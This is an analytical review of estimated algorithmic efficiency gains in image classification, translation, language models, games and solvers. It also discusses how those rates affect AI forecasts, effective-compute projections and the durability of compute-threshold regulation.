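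## Whether language has progressed faster than other domains

Language and image classification seem to have progressed at about the same rate where researchers have measured them in the same way. Translation is the exception, with a doubling time of 6 months compared with 16 months for images, but the translation figure covers only three years and ends with the arrival of the Transformer. Estimated rates for recent language models are even higher, but they come from benchmark scores, and nobody seems to have measured image systems that way.

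Hernandez and Brown suspected, without much confidence, that further measurements would show similar progress in image recognition, language and games. But they also cited the translation result as a reason to think that the 25-fold gain on ImageNet by 2018 understated progress for the largest AI systems.

### The estimates in one table

The table also covers reinforcement learning, games and solvers. Dorner (2021) studied reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*. Solvers are programs that find the best solution to planning problems such as scheduling. One solver figure comes from *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), and the others come from Bixby (2012) and Koch and colleagues (2022), as later papers report them.

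In the method column, "fixed score" means a comparison at one performance threshold, and "statistical model" means an equation fitted to many published systems.

| Task and source | Period | Method | Threshold or reference | Doubling time (months) | Yearly multiple | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Fixed score | AlexNet's accuracy | 16 | 1.7x | – |
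| Images, Hernandez and Brown | 2015–2019 | Fixed score | ResNet-50's accuracy | 12–18 | 1.6–2x | – |
| Images, Erdil and Besiroglu | 2012–2022 | Statistical model | Many accuracies | 9 | 2.5x | 4–25 months |
| Translation, Hernandez and Brown | 2014–2017 | Fixed score | Seq2seq, 34.8 BLEU | 6 | 4x | – |
| Translation, Hernandez and Brown | 2016–2017 | Fixed score | GNMT, 39.9 BLEU | 4 | 8x | – |
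| Language modelling, Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Statistical model | Many perplexities | 8 | 2.8x | 5–14 months, later 2–22 (90%) |
| Language modelling, Ho and colleagues | Up to 2023 | Fixed score | Megatron-LM and ALiBi | 12 and 17 | 2x and 1.7x | – |
| Language modelling, Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Experiments, extrapolated | LSTM, large training runs | 11 | 2.1x | 9–15 months (sensitivity test) |
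| Language modelling, Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Experiments | LSTM, $10^{16}$ FLOP | 30 | 1.3x | – |
| Language benchmarks, Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Experiments | 2019 recipe and data | 18 | 1.6x | – |
| Language benchmarks, Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | Statistical model | MMLU-Pro scores | 7 | 3.4x | – |
| Language benchmarks, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2023–2025 | Statistical model | 38 benchmarks | 5 | 6x | 1x–50x a year |
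| Language benchmarks, MIRI | 2023–2025 | Fixed score | Several index scores | 2–3 | 16–60x | 2x–200x a year (80%) |
| Running language models, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | 2024–2025 | Prices, less hardware gains | Fixed benchmark score | 8 | 3x | – |
| Go, Hernandez and Brown | About 1 year | Fixed score | AlphaGo Zero | 4 | 8x | – |
| Dota 2, Hernandez and Brown | 2 months | Fixed score | OpenAI Five | 0.8 | 16,000x | – |
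| Atari games, Dorner | 2015–2020 | Fixed score, in samples | Four older systems | 10–18 | 1.6–2.3x | – |
| Simulated robots, Dorner | Up to 2020 | Fixed score, in samples | Various scores | 4–24 | 1.4–8x | – |
| Linear programming, Bixby | 1988–1995 | Solving time | Older solver | 8 | 2.7x | – |
| Linear programming, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | Solving time | Older solver | 72 | 1.1x | – |
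| Mixed integer programming, Hernandez and Brown | 21 years to about 2012 | Solving time | 1,892 problems | 13 | 1.9x | – |
| Mixed integer programming, *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* | 1991–2015 | Solving time | Older solver | 15 | 1.8x | – |
| Mixed integer programming, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | Solving time | Older solver | 40 | 1.2x | – |

### Comparing like with like

Translation has progressed clearly faster than image classification when each is measured at a fixed score, but estimates from statistical models show similar rates for images and language. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed for image classification halves every 9 months. Both also worked on the study that estimated 8 months for language, using much the same method. Over seven years, these rates give savings of about 650-fold and 1,400-fold, which differ by a factor of two. The 16-month and 6-month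 rates measured at a fixed score give savings that differ by a factor of several hundred.

The two intervals overlap almost completely, so the data give no reason to think that language progressed faster. The intervals are also too wide to show that the rates were equal, since either field could have progressed twice as fast as the other.

Comparisons at fixed scores don't show faster progress in language modelling either. The revised paper by Ho and colleagues gives doubling times of 12 and 17 months at the performance levels of two older language models, compared with 12 to 18 months for image classification. However, two checks in the preprint gave 6 and 7 months, so these few comparisons are weak evidence.

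A fair comparison should also use similar amounts of compute, because some gains grow with scale. Curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues imply that a Transformer is about 18 times as efficient as an LSTM at $2.7 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, the compute used to train AlexNet. Including their 2x gain from mixture-of-experts designs gives about 35x over eleven years, a doubling every 26 months, which is slower than for images. If better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens contributed as much as Gundlach and colleagues allow for, the total would be about 180x, a doubling every 18 months.

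This match is rough, because AlexNet was the best image classifier of its day, while a language model with so little training is very poor. But it agrees with *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which summarizes progress in language pretraining as 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x at the frontier. The 1.7x a year for images at AlexNet's level lies between these two rates.

The 44-fold saving in the OpenAI image series excludes gains from better data, because every network trained on the same 1.28 million images. Most language estimates include those gains. In Patel and Han's experiments, newer model recipes alone doubled efficiency only every 39 months, much more slowly than the image rate, although the period they studied begins after the Transformer was introduced.

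The main image estimates are lower than most of the rates from recent benchmark scores. The highest of these image estimates is 2.5x a year, compared with 6x for language in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Erdil and Besiroglu's fitted equation implies faster rates for very accurate classifiers, such as 4.7x a year at 84% top-1 accuracy and far more at 88%. But these accuracies are close to or above the maximum the equation allows, and nobody has tested the rates by training systems. The 6x figure describes the most capable models at each date. For the models with the best algorithms at each date, whatever their size, the same paper gives 9x, with estimates from 3x to 40x. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, puts published estimates at 3x to 60x.

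These figures include gains from reasoning training and from data chosen to suit the tasks, and some also include distillation. They cover later years than the image estimates. To find out how much of the difference comes from the field itself, researchers would need a similar scale that combines many image benchmarks, and compute estimates for recent image systems.

Several recent works use one rate for both fields. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses 0.4 orders of magnitude a year for each, or 2.5x. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* pools an estimate for running language models with three for training and also gets about 2.5x. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives a tenfold gain every two to five years for image classification, game-playing and language modelling together, or a doubling every 7 to 18 months. All three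 rely on a handful of earlier studies, so they add little new evidence that the rates are equal.

### Why translation looks faster

The image classification record doesn't support one possible explanation, that the years from 2014 to 2017 were unusually good for neural networks in general. Between GoogLeNet in September 2014 and ShuffleNet in July 2017, the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy fell 4.8-fold. Efficiency therefore doubled every 15 months, which is close to the average for the whole series.

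However, a rate over three years depends heavily on where the period begins and ends:

| Period | Image record at the start | Image record at the end | Saving | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2014 to July 2017 | GoogLeNet | ShuffleNet | 4.8x | 15 |
| September 2014 to June 2017 | GoogLeNet | MobileNet | 2.6x | 24 |
| August 2014 to July 2017 | AlexNet | ShuffleNet | 21x | 8 |

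Moving one end of the period by a month changes the doubling time from 15 months to either 24 or 8. The timing of the endpoints could also explain much of translation's lead, because the translation series ends on the day of its largest jump.

A 61-fold saving spread over seven years, the length of the image series, would mean a doubling time of 14 months. This assumes translation made no further progress in the four years after the Transformer, which is probably too pessimistic. If efficiency had kept improving at the image rate for those four years, it would have gained another factor of 8, for a total of about 490x and a doubling time of 9.4 months. Keeping up the 6-month rate would have required a further 256x over the same four years. Nobody has measured which of these happened. Progress in language modelling doesn't seem to have slowed after 2017, so a doubling time of roughly 8 to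 10 months is more plausible for translation than 6 or 14.

The older systems also differed in quality. Hernandez and Brown point out that AlexNet's developers had tuned it heavily for the exact accuracy level used in the comparison. Seq2seq, an early demonstration, reached its score only by combining five models, which accounts for a factor of 5 in the 61x gain. Without that factor, the doubling time would be about 9 months.

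There may also be real differences between the fields. One could be research effort, but the evidence is thin. Hernandez and Brown cite figures showing that yearly private investment in AI startups grew from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, without a breakdown by field. Image classification had its own annual contest until 2017, so it probably didn't lag for lack of attention. Effort could matter more for recent language models. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, staff numbers at leading AI companies have more than doubled every year since ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

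Translation may also have had more room for improvement. Convolutional networks for images were more than twenty years old when AlexNet appeared. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and reduced its error rate by 60% with modern training methods, without enlarging it. AlexNet already used some of these methods, such as dropout, so the gains from those predate the image series. Purely neural translation was new in 2014, and researchers hadn't yet made the obvious improvements.

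The translation systems also used more compute. Seq2seq took 150 times as much as AlexNet by the published figures, or about 40 times by the direct count. If the Transformer's advantage grows with scale as quickly in translation as Gundlach and colleagues found in language modelling, the extra compute would make the measured gain three to four times larger than at AlexNet's scale. A test at AlexNet's level could miss similar gains in image classification. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that Karpathy's miniature vision transformer performed poorly with no more compute than the 1989 network, even though large vision transformers do very well.

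The choice of dates and the weak baseline are enough to explain most of the gap. The real differences could also explain part of it, but no study has measured how much each contributed.

### How large the Transformer's gain was

Translation's lead comes largely from the Transformer, so the size of that lead depends on how much compute the Transformer saved. The main estimates range from 7x to 77x, mostly because researchers compared the Transformer with different older methods.

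| Gain | Task | Compared with | Compute of the older method (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61x | Translation | Five seq2seq LSTMs from 2014 | $4 \times 10^{19}$ |
| 9x | Translation | GNMT, deep LSTMs with attention, from 2016 | $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ |
| 7.2x (3.3x–45.7x) | Language modelling | Average of other designs with the same date, size and data | Large enough to match a $10^{25}$ FLOP Transformer |
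| 77x | Language modelling | A plain one-layer LSTM | About $5 \times 10^{19}$ |

The low estimates compare the Transformer with designs in use around the time it appeared, while the high ones compare it with simpler recurrent networks. The 61x figure therefore covers everything researchers learned about neural translation between 2014 and 2017, including attention.

The curves behind the 77x estimate would predict a gain of about 100x at GNMT's level of compute, but the measured gain was only 9x. This gap suggests that a plain LSTM was a much weaker baseline than the best recurrent systems of 2016, though it doesn't prove that the curves are wrong, because the tasks differ.

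The methods also treat scale differently. Ho and colleagues used an equation that keeps the gain nearly constant as compute grows, while the 77x comes from extending curves on which the gain increases with compute. The 61x and 77x figures are close partly by coincidence, because a fivefold ensemble penalty contributes to only one of them.

The most useful estimate for comparing fields is how much less compute the Transformer needed than the best alternative at the time. The reduction was probably around 7x to 9x, or about four years of progress at the rate for image classification. The largest single step in the image classification record was GoogLeNet's 4.3x. Language therefore seems to have had a bigger breakthrough than image classification, but one larger step doesn't establish a faster long-term rate.

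### Go, Dota 2 and reinforcement learning

The fastest rates in the table come from games. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are DeepMind programs that learned to play Go by playing against themselves. Hernandez and Brown estimate that AlphaZero's whole training took 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero's, and that it matched the older program after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps:

$$4.4 \times \frac{700{,}000}{390{,}000} \approx 8$$

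OpenAI Five is a system that plays the video game Dota 2. Two months after it beat the professional team OG, OpenAI had trained a new version, called Rerun, to the same level with a fifth of the compute. Part of the reduction came from training on fixed rules rather than from better methods. The original system trained for ten months, during which the game's developers changed the rules about every two weeks, while Rerun trained only on the final version.

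Hernandez and Brown warn against comparing these two rates with those for images and translation. Both cover short periods and mostly reflect the work of one research group, whereas progress in the other fields came from a large community. A fivefold gain every two months would compound to about 16,000x in a year, which clearly should not be read as a forecast. They also calculate that Go would need only another 3x gain over the next five years, and Dota another 5x, to surpass the image rate. Go's average would still slow from a doubling every 4 months to one about every 16 months.

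Dorner provides a longer record for reinforcement learning. He used published training curves to count the samples, or steps of experience, that a system needs to reach a given score. On 57 Atari games, sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months, depending on which older system set the score. For simulated robots, it doubled every 5 to 24 months, with an average of 11, when the system received exact measurements of the robot's position and movement. When the system had to learn from images, the range was 4 to 9 months, with an average of 5. Ho and colleagues summarise these results as 5 to 18 months, although Dorner's ranges run from 4 to 24.

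Dorner's rates measure sample efficiency. A method can learn from fewer samples by using a larger network or by training on each sample many times, but both take more FLOP. The rates therefore can't show whether compute efficiency improved faster or slower in reinforcement learning than in language.

His work is more useful for showing how such rates can mislead. When he fitted a trend only to the results that set new records, the doubling time could be short even if progress had stalled for long periods. Some of the fastest rates for learning from images also came from comparing later systems with a weak early one. Both problems affect the translation figures. Progress on Atari was uneven, with almost none in 2016 and a new burst after a breakthrough in 2017.

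Progress also depended on how much attention researchers gave a problem. Two of the best results of 2019 for learning Atari games from very few samples came from changing the settings of a method first tested in 2017. The apparent progress required no new idea, and researchers had evidently become more interested in saving samples.

### Solvers, SAT and chess

Solvers have the longest records. In linear programming, a solver chooses quantities, such as how much of each product a factory should make, to get the best result within given limits. Mixed integer programming is harder because some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries. Progress is easy to measure because researchers can run old and new versions of a solver on the same computer.

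Using Bixby's set of 1,892 problems, Hernandez and Brown calculate that mixed integer solvers doubled in speed every 13 months over 21 years. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* gives a 780,000x speedup from software alone between 1991 and 2015, or a doubling every 15 months. Both doubling times are slightly shorter than the 16 months for image classification, and the progress lasted much longer.

Bixby's result calls for caution because he ran Gurobi, which sells such a solver, and had an incentive to show large gains. But he stopped each attempt after 30,000 seconds, which probably made the older solvers look better than they were. Hernandez and Brown add that the solvers' algorithmic progress was the fastest they knew of in a related field over that period.

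Koch and colleagues found much slower progress between about 2001 and 2020. According to Ho and colleagues, better algorithms made mixed integer solvers 50 times faster, doubling their speed every 40 months, and linear programming solvers 9 times faster, doubling their speed every six years. Hardware became 20 times faster. The larger advance was in solving problems that had previously been out of reach. On a recent benchmark, 62% of the problems went from needing more than 24 hours to an average of 104 seconds, a gain of at least 800-fold from hardware and software together. A recent survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), puts the combined speedup of mixed integer solvers since the early 2000s at between a thousandfold and a millionfold. The combined speedup from Koch and colleagues, 50 times 20, or a thousandfold, is at the bottom of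 that range.

The rate of progress in linear programming has changed greatly over time. Ho and colleagues report that new versions of the solver CPLEX made it over 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995. Its speed doubled every 8 months, the same rate they estimate for language models. After 2001, the doubling time was about nine times as long. A claim that one field progresses faster than another therefore needs to specify the years it covers.

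Solvers have also had sudden improvements. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes a mixed integer solver that became almost ten times faster from one version to the next, when its developers added cutting planes (extra constraints that rule out fractional answers) and supporting features. If the two versions came out a year apart, comparing only those two would give a doubling time of under 4 months, whereas the average over decades was 13 to 15 months. The step from GNMT to the Transformer is about the same size and gives a similarly misleading rate.

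In several other fields, software has improved about as fast as hardware, or more slowly. Ho and colleagues describe a test of SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. Fichte and colleagues ran 2019 solvers on computers from around 1999, and old solvers on 2019 computers. Both combinations solved a similar number of problems, so better algorithms had contributed about as much as better hardware. Erdil and Besiroglu report Adamczewski's finding that hardware explained about twice as much of the improvement in computer chess as software did.

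Grace's 2013 study, *Algorithmic progress in six domains*, reached a similar conclusion. It covered SAT solving, games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. The gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware. If hardware performance doubles every two years and Grace's percentages compare numbers of doublings, then performance from algorithms doubles every two to four years.

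Epoch AI writes that algorithmic progress has been faster in language models than in many other fields of computing. This is true for SAT solving, chess and recent solvers, but not clearly true for image classification, and not true for linear programming between 1988 and 1995.

### Why the measured fields may not be typical

Sherry and Thompson's 2021 study was broader, drawing on 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. According to the summary in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026), 14% of the 113 problems they studied had improved dramatically, 30% to 43% had improved at least as fast as Moore's law, and about half had improved very little.

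One reason is that many problems already have the best possible type of algorithm. For example, a basic method for sorting a list of $n$ items takes on the order of $n^2$ steps, while a good one takes about $n \log_2 n$. That is about 100 times fewer steps for 1,000 items, and about 50,000 times fewer for a million. But mathematicians have proved that the number of steps can't grow more slowly than $n \log n$ for any method that works by comparing items, so such methods can't make this kind of gain again. Liu and colleagues found that around half of the problems in their dataset had already reached such a limit.

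The example also shows that scale-dependent gains aren't unique to neural networks. Sherry and Thompson's share of 30% to 43% is for problems with an input of about a million items, and it changes with input size.

Programs can get faster even when this measure shows little improvement. Sherry and Thompson looked at how the number of steps grows with problem size, and practical gains can come from elsewhere. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* notes that the ellipsoid method for linear programming has a better theoretical guarantee than the simplex method but has never performed well in practice. The large speedups came from improved versions of simplex.

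Researchers who measure progress usually choose fields that have progressed. Hernandez and Brown chose tasks that had received heavy investment and on which people agreed that AI had advanced a lot. Dorner chose popular tasks of moderate difficulty. Grace called her own estimates "optimistic" because fast-moving problems get more attention, problems with good measures probably progress faster, and the people who report progress may want it to look large. Sherry and Thompson's work is less exposed to this bias because it draws on textbooks, which also cover problems on which progress has stopped.

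This selection probably exaggerates how fast AI has progressed relative to the rest of computing. It affects the comparison between language and images less, since researchers picked both for their success. The choice of translation systems is also selective, however. The comparison includes the Transformer because it was a breakthrough and leaves out the many translation papers whose methods saved no compute.

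Hernandez and Brown thought the methods behind the image gains might save little compute on some tasks that didn't meet their criteria, such as some kinds of reasoning. Later evidence from language models suggests otherwise for at least one such task, mathematics, where Zhang, Jin and colleagues found continuing gains, though they found little change on most of their benchmarks. Progress may therefore differ as much between tasks within language as it does between language and images.

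## What the rates imply for forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters usually multiply growth in physical compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency. The main rates of efficiency growth for images and language range from 1.7x to 4x a year, which compound to between 13-fold and 1,000-fold over five years.

### Multiplying efficiency by compute

Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by the 25-fold efficiency gain on ImageNet. Using other doubling times for the same six years gives very different totals:

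| Assumed efficiency gain | Factor over six years | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Measured on ImageNet | 25 | 7.5 million |
| Doubling every 9 months | $2^{72/9} = 256$ | 77 million |
| Doubling every 6 months | $2^{72/6} = 4{,}096$ | 1.2 billion |

No measurement shows which total is closest to the truth. Hernandez and Brown define effective compute by imagining that developers had scaled up 2012 models to match those of 2018, using more compute, parameters and data and some tuning, but no new ideas. Nobody trained such models. Hernandez and Brown suggest testing something similar by asking physicists and mathematicians who don't know modern methods to work on the same problems, but they think this would cost too much.

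The next table gives projections for five years ahead. Its last two columns show how long effective compute would take to grow 1,000-fold. The first of these assumes that physical compute keeps growing 5x a year, and the second assumes that it stops growing.

| Rate of algorithmic progress | Efficiency factor after five years | Time to 1,000x, compute growing 5x a year | Time to 1,000x, compute constant |
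|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 16 months | 13 | 39 months | 13 years |
| 2.1x a year | 41 | 35 months | 9 years |
| Doubling every 9 months | about 100 | 33 months | 7.5 years |
| Doubling every 8 months | 180 | 31 months | 6.6 years |
| Doubling every 6 months | 1,000 | 28 months | 5 years |

The efficiency factors differ 76-fold, but the forecast dates differ by less than a year while compute grows 5x a year, because compute growth accounts for most of the forecast progress. If compute stopped growing, the dates would differ by about eight years. The choice of rate therefore matters most in forecasts where money, chips or electricity run short. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats a shortage of money as a real possibility, since the largest training runs already cost about 500 million dollars in compute and the next generation may cost 1 to 10 billion.

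### When a rate applies elsewhere

Using an image rate to forecast language models is less risky than the 2020 figures suggested, because studies with similar methods found similar rates in both fields. What the rate measures matters more than which field it comes from. The 16-month doubling time describes how quickly the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell when the training images stayed the same. A forecast of the largest language models needs to account for compute reductions in very large training runs, including any from better data, so 16 months is probably too slow. It would be a better guide to how quickly better methods alone reduce the compute needed for an existing, modest capability.

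Hernandez and Brown expected similar rates only on tasks that, like the ones they chose, had heavy investment and widely recognised progress. A task that few people work on doesn't meet these conditions, even if it also involves images or text.

A rate from a short period is safer to extend if the period contains several separate improvements and shifting its start or end date changes the rate little. The ImageNet series meets both conditions, while the 6-month translation rate, which ends on the day of its largest jump, meets neither. The rate of 6x a year from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* draws on many models, but they span only about two years, so extending it for a decade would also be risky.

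Any extrapolation also assumes that research effort keeps growing. Hernandez and Brown cite a finding that the usual doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and they think rising investment was probably important for algorithmic progress too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that OpenAI's staff has recently grown by about 2.3x a year. Ten years at that rate would multiply the staff by about 4,000, so the growth has to slow down. Efficiency gains would probably slow as well, unless AI systems took over much of the research.

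### The rates in current forecasts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a rate of 3x a year and says that studies can't rule out 2x to 6x. This range is close to the 5-to-14-month interval in the preprint by Ho and colleagues, which equals 1.8x to 5.3x a year. Their revised interval, 1.5x to 64x, is much wider.

The report adds that at the upper bound, models could reach the same capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. That range is too low, because four years at the upper bound of 6x a year would reduce compute about 1,300-fold. A 10-fold to 100-fold reduction corresponds to 1.8x to 3.2x a year, so a regulator who relied on the printed figure would be preparing for something close to the central estimate, not the upper bound.

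The uncertainty about efficiency is also much larger than the report's uncertainty about chips. The report projects that at current growth rates, the largest training run in 2030 will use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, and that chip production could support 100,000 times as much, a tenfold difference. Over the seven years from GPT-4's release in 2023 to 2030, efficiency gains of 2x and 6x a year would differ by a factor of about 2,200.

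Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, multiply three yearly rates:

$$1.5 \text{ (hardware)} \times 2.5 \text{ (investment)} \times 3 \text{ (algorithms)} = 11.25$$

They round this down to 10x a year, which gives a 10-billion-fold increase in effective compute over a decade. They attribute the 3x to the two ImageNet studies and describe it as about twice the rate of Moore's law, but those studies found about 1.7x and 2.5x a year. The 3x may come from doubling their 1.5x a year for hardware. If so, that's a mistake, because progress at twice the speed means applying the 1.5x twice a year, which gives 2.25x.

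If algorithms improve 2.5x a year, effective compute would grow about 9.5x a year, so their rounded 10x is still reasonable. If algorithms improve 1.7x a year, it would grow 6.3x a year, or about 100-million-fold over a decade, which is a hundredth of their figure. They also cite the 6x estimate for language models, which would give 22.5x a year. Their rate is therefore conservative compared with recent language benchmarks, but not with the older image series. The decade-long projection also requires investment to grow about 9,500-fold.

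Genewein and colleagues also consider a case in which investment stops growing. They assume that better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload by at least 4x each year, so a job that costs 1 billion dollars today would cost just under 1,000 dollars in ten years. If algorithms improved by only 1.7x a year, the same job would cost roughly 100,000 dollars.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a small change in the image estimate is enough to move the central result across a critical line. The paper models a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems speed up AI research without any growth in compute or human staff. One condition is that each doubling of cumulative research effort at least doubles efficiency. Here efficiency means the research output from a given amount of compute spent running models, so rates for training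 are only a proxy. The paper averages four estimates, in natural-log units per year:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.17) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.99 + 0.09 + 0.92) \approx 0.92$$

The 1.17 comes from the falling price of running language models, the 0.99 from Ho and colleagues, the 0.09 from the part of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues found at every scale, and the 0.92 from Erdil and Besiroglu's 9-month estimate for image classification. The average is about 2.5x a year. Research effort grew by 0.86 a year in the same units, so the ratio of the average to this growth is 1.07, just above the required 1.

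Replacing the 9-month image estimate with Hernandez and Brown's 16 months lowers the average to 0.85 and the ratio to 0.99, just short of meeting the condition. The difference is tiny compared with the paper's 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, so neither value is enough to determine whether the acceleration would occur. It occurs in 49% of the paper's simulations, and knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether it does.

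The 0.09 comes from an older version of Gundlach and colleagues' work, but the average is unaffected because the scale-independent gain is about 2.6x in both versions. Using only this gain makes sense in a model with fixed compute, but the estimates from Ho and colleagues and from prices may include scale-dependent gains. If 0.09 were the whole rate, the ratio would be about 0.1 and the acceleration wouldn't happen. That is probably too pessimistic, since the 0.09 leaves out better data and everything developers do after pretraining.

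*The Closing Window* cites a range of 3x to 60x a year but doesn't calculate anything from it. The 60x is MIRI's estimate of catch-up progress, which is relevant because the paper asks whether governments could still stop people from building dangerous AI as the compute required falls. But the median in the same data is only 16x, and some of that progress comes from training on the output of larger models. If governments prevented anyone from training a dangerous model, nobody could train on its output, so catch-up would probably be slower under the rules the paper proposes.

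### If gains depend on scale

Based on their experiments, Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the past gain in efficiency to methods that help more in larger training runs. This suggests that many forecasts may be wrong to treat efficiency as growing independently of compute.

If they are right, large developers have benefited far more than small ones, and an industry-wide rate greatly overstates what a small developer gains by adopting new methods in its own training. Small developers can still benefit indirectly, by using models that large companies release or by training on those models' output.

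Slower growth in compute would also slow measured algorithmic progress. The 63% yearly growth in the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM assumes that compute grows 4.1x a year. If compute grew 2x a year, which is about half as many doublings, the advantage would grow by about 28% a year, and it would not grow at all if compute stayed constant.

Forecasters should be careful about adding this kind of gain to projections that start from current methods. A developer who trains a current Transformer with five times the compute has five times the effective compute by today's standards, no matter how much the gap with LSTMs widens. Multiplying that by a historical rate that includes the gap would assume improvements that only new methods can provide.

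Scale-dependent methods are also harder to discover. Because Kaplan's and Chinchilla's rules do about equally well at $10^{19}$ FLOP, a trial at that scale would give no reason to switch from one to the other. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might do worse in small trials and better in large ones, so a developer without enough compute for the large trial would reject them.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) forecasts METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled human) that an AI system completes half the time. In its model, algorithmic progress depends on compute because researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Since compute and the time horizon have both grown at steady rates, the model implies that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the time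 horizon.

Forecasts of effective compute depend on whether efficiency growth slows when compute growth does. Suppose compute grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x, so effective compute grows 15x a year. Then compute growth halves on a logarithmic scale, to 2.2x a year. If efficiency keeps growing 3x a year, effective compute grows 6.7x a year, or about 14,000-fold over five years. If efficiency growth also halves on a logarithmic scale, to 1.7x a year, effective compute grows 3.9x a year, or about 870-fold over five years.

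The paper acknowledges that its assumption, which rules out AI systems accelerating research without more compute, is contestable. Past data can't easily show whether the assumption is right, because compute growth never slowed for long during this period.

### How much compute past innovations needed

The opposing view is that researchers can keep finding better methods with limited compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, looked for evidence in 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors. For each innovation, he added up the compute used in all the original paper's experiments and estimated the hardware's speed in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s).

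| Innovation | Experiments (FLOP) | Hardware (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split words into fragments | $9.0 \times 10^{18}$ | 23 |
| Transformer | $4.0 \times 10^{19}$ | 85 |
| RMSNorm | $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ | 149 |
| FlashAttention | $6.2 \times 10^{20}$ | 2,540 |
| ZeRO, a way to spread training across many chips | negligible | 50,000 |

About half of the innovations would still have been possible under a cap set at GPT-2's training compute or at eight H100 chips. A quarter of them needed almost no training compute, often because they perform the same calculation more efficiently and can be tested without a full training run. Some of these, such as ZeRO, need a lot of hardware for a short time, so a limit on total FLOP would allow them but a limit on chips would not. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.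 He also expects US export controls on AI chips to have little effect on algorithmic progress in rival countries.

However, counting innovations gives each one the same weight. Losing half of them could eliminate very little progress or nearly all of it, depending on which half. The Transformer lends some support to Barnett's side, since its developers ran their experiments on a single machine with eight GPUs. It is the largest scale-dependent gain that Gundlach and colleagues identify, and discovering it didn't require a large computer, although most of its benefit came later, in larger runs.

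Barnett's figures also leave out failed experiments, the earlier work that each innovation built on, later tests at larger scale, and innovations that companies kept secret. The figures therefore understate how much compute the research used. However, researchers with less compute would probably have run smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones sooner, so they may have used more compute than they needed.

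Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the FLOP used grew 2.5x a year (95% interval 1.9x to 3.4x), much faster than the 1.3x a year at which computing gets cheaper. If this continued until 2028, the median innovation of this kind would take about $10^{24}$ FLOP, and Barnett accepts that a cap at that level might slow progress. But the trend may only mean that researchers use whatever compute they have, and Barnett thinks better hardware explains at least part of it.

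The two sides disagree less than it seems, because a method can be discovered with little compute and still need a large training run to yield large gains. It is still unclear whether the benefits of the next important methods will be visible in small experiments, as the Transformer's were, or only in large ones.

### What this means for compute thresholds

Some existing and proposed rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. If a capability takes less compute each year, developers can eventually reach it without crossing the threshold. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a dangerous capability now takes $10^{26}$ FLOP and the threshold is $10^{24}$. The safety margin is 100-fold, and how long it lasts depends on the rate:

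| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until the margin is gone |
|---|---|
| 1.3x (experiments at $10^{16}$ FLOP) | 17 years |
| 1.7x (images, AlexNet's accuracy) | 9 years |
| 3x (central estimate of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*) | 4 years |
| 6x (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 2.6 years |
| 16x (median catch-up rate) | 20 months |
| 60x (upper figure in *The Closing Window*) | 13 months |

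If efficiency keeps improving under limited compute, governments would have to keep lowering the threshold. *The Closing Window*, which Barnett also wrote, explains that they would then have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, until enforcement became impractical. In the extreme case, one consumer graphics chip would be enough to train a dangerous model. The paper therefore also proposes restricting research on more capable general-purpose AI, which it says would probably be necessary to hold back AI for more than a few months. Whether the limit would be a few months depends on how fast efficiency improves. In half a year, the compute needed would fall 1.7-fold at 3x a year and 7.7-fold at 60x a year.

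To restrict research, the paper suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly, which may be feasible because relatively few people can advance the frontier. But researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate, states might refuse to open classified programs to inspectors, and AI systems that do research would make controls on people much less effective.

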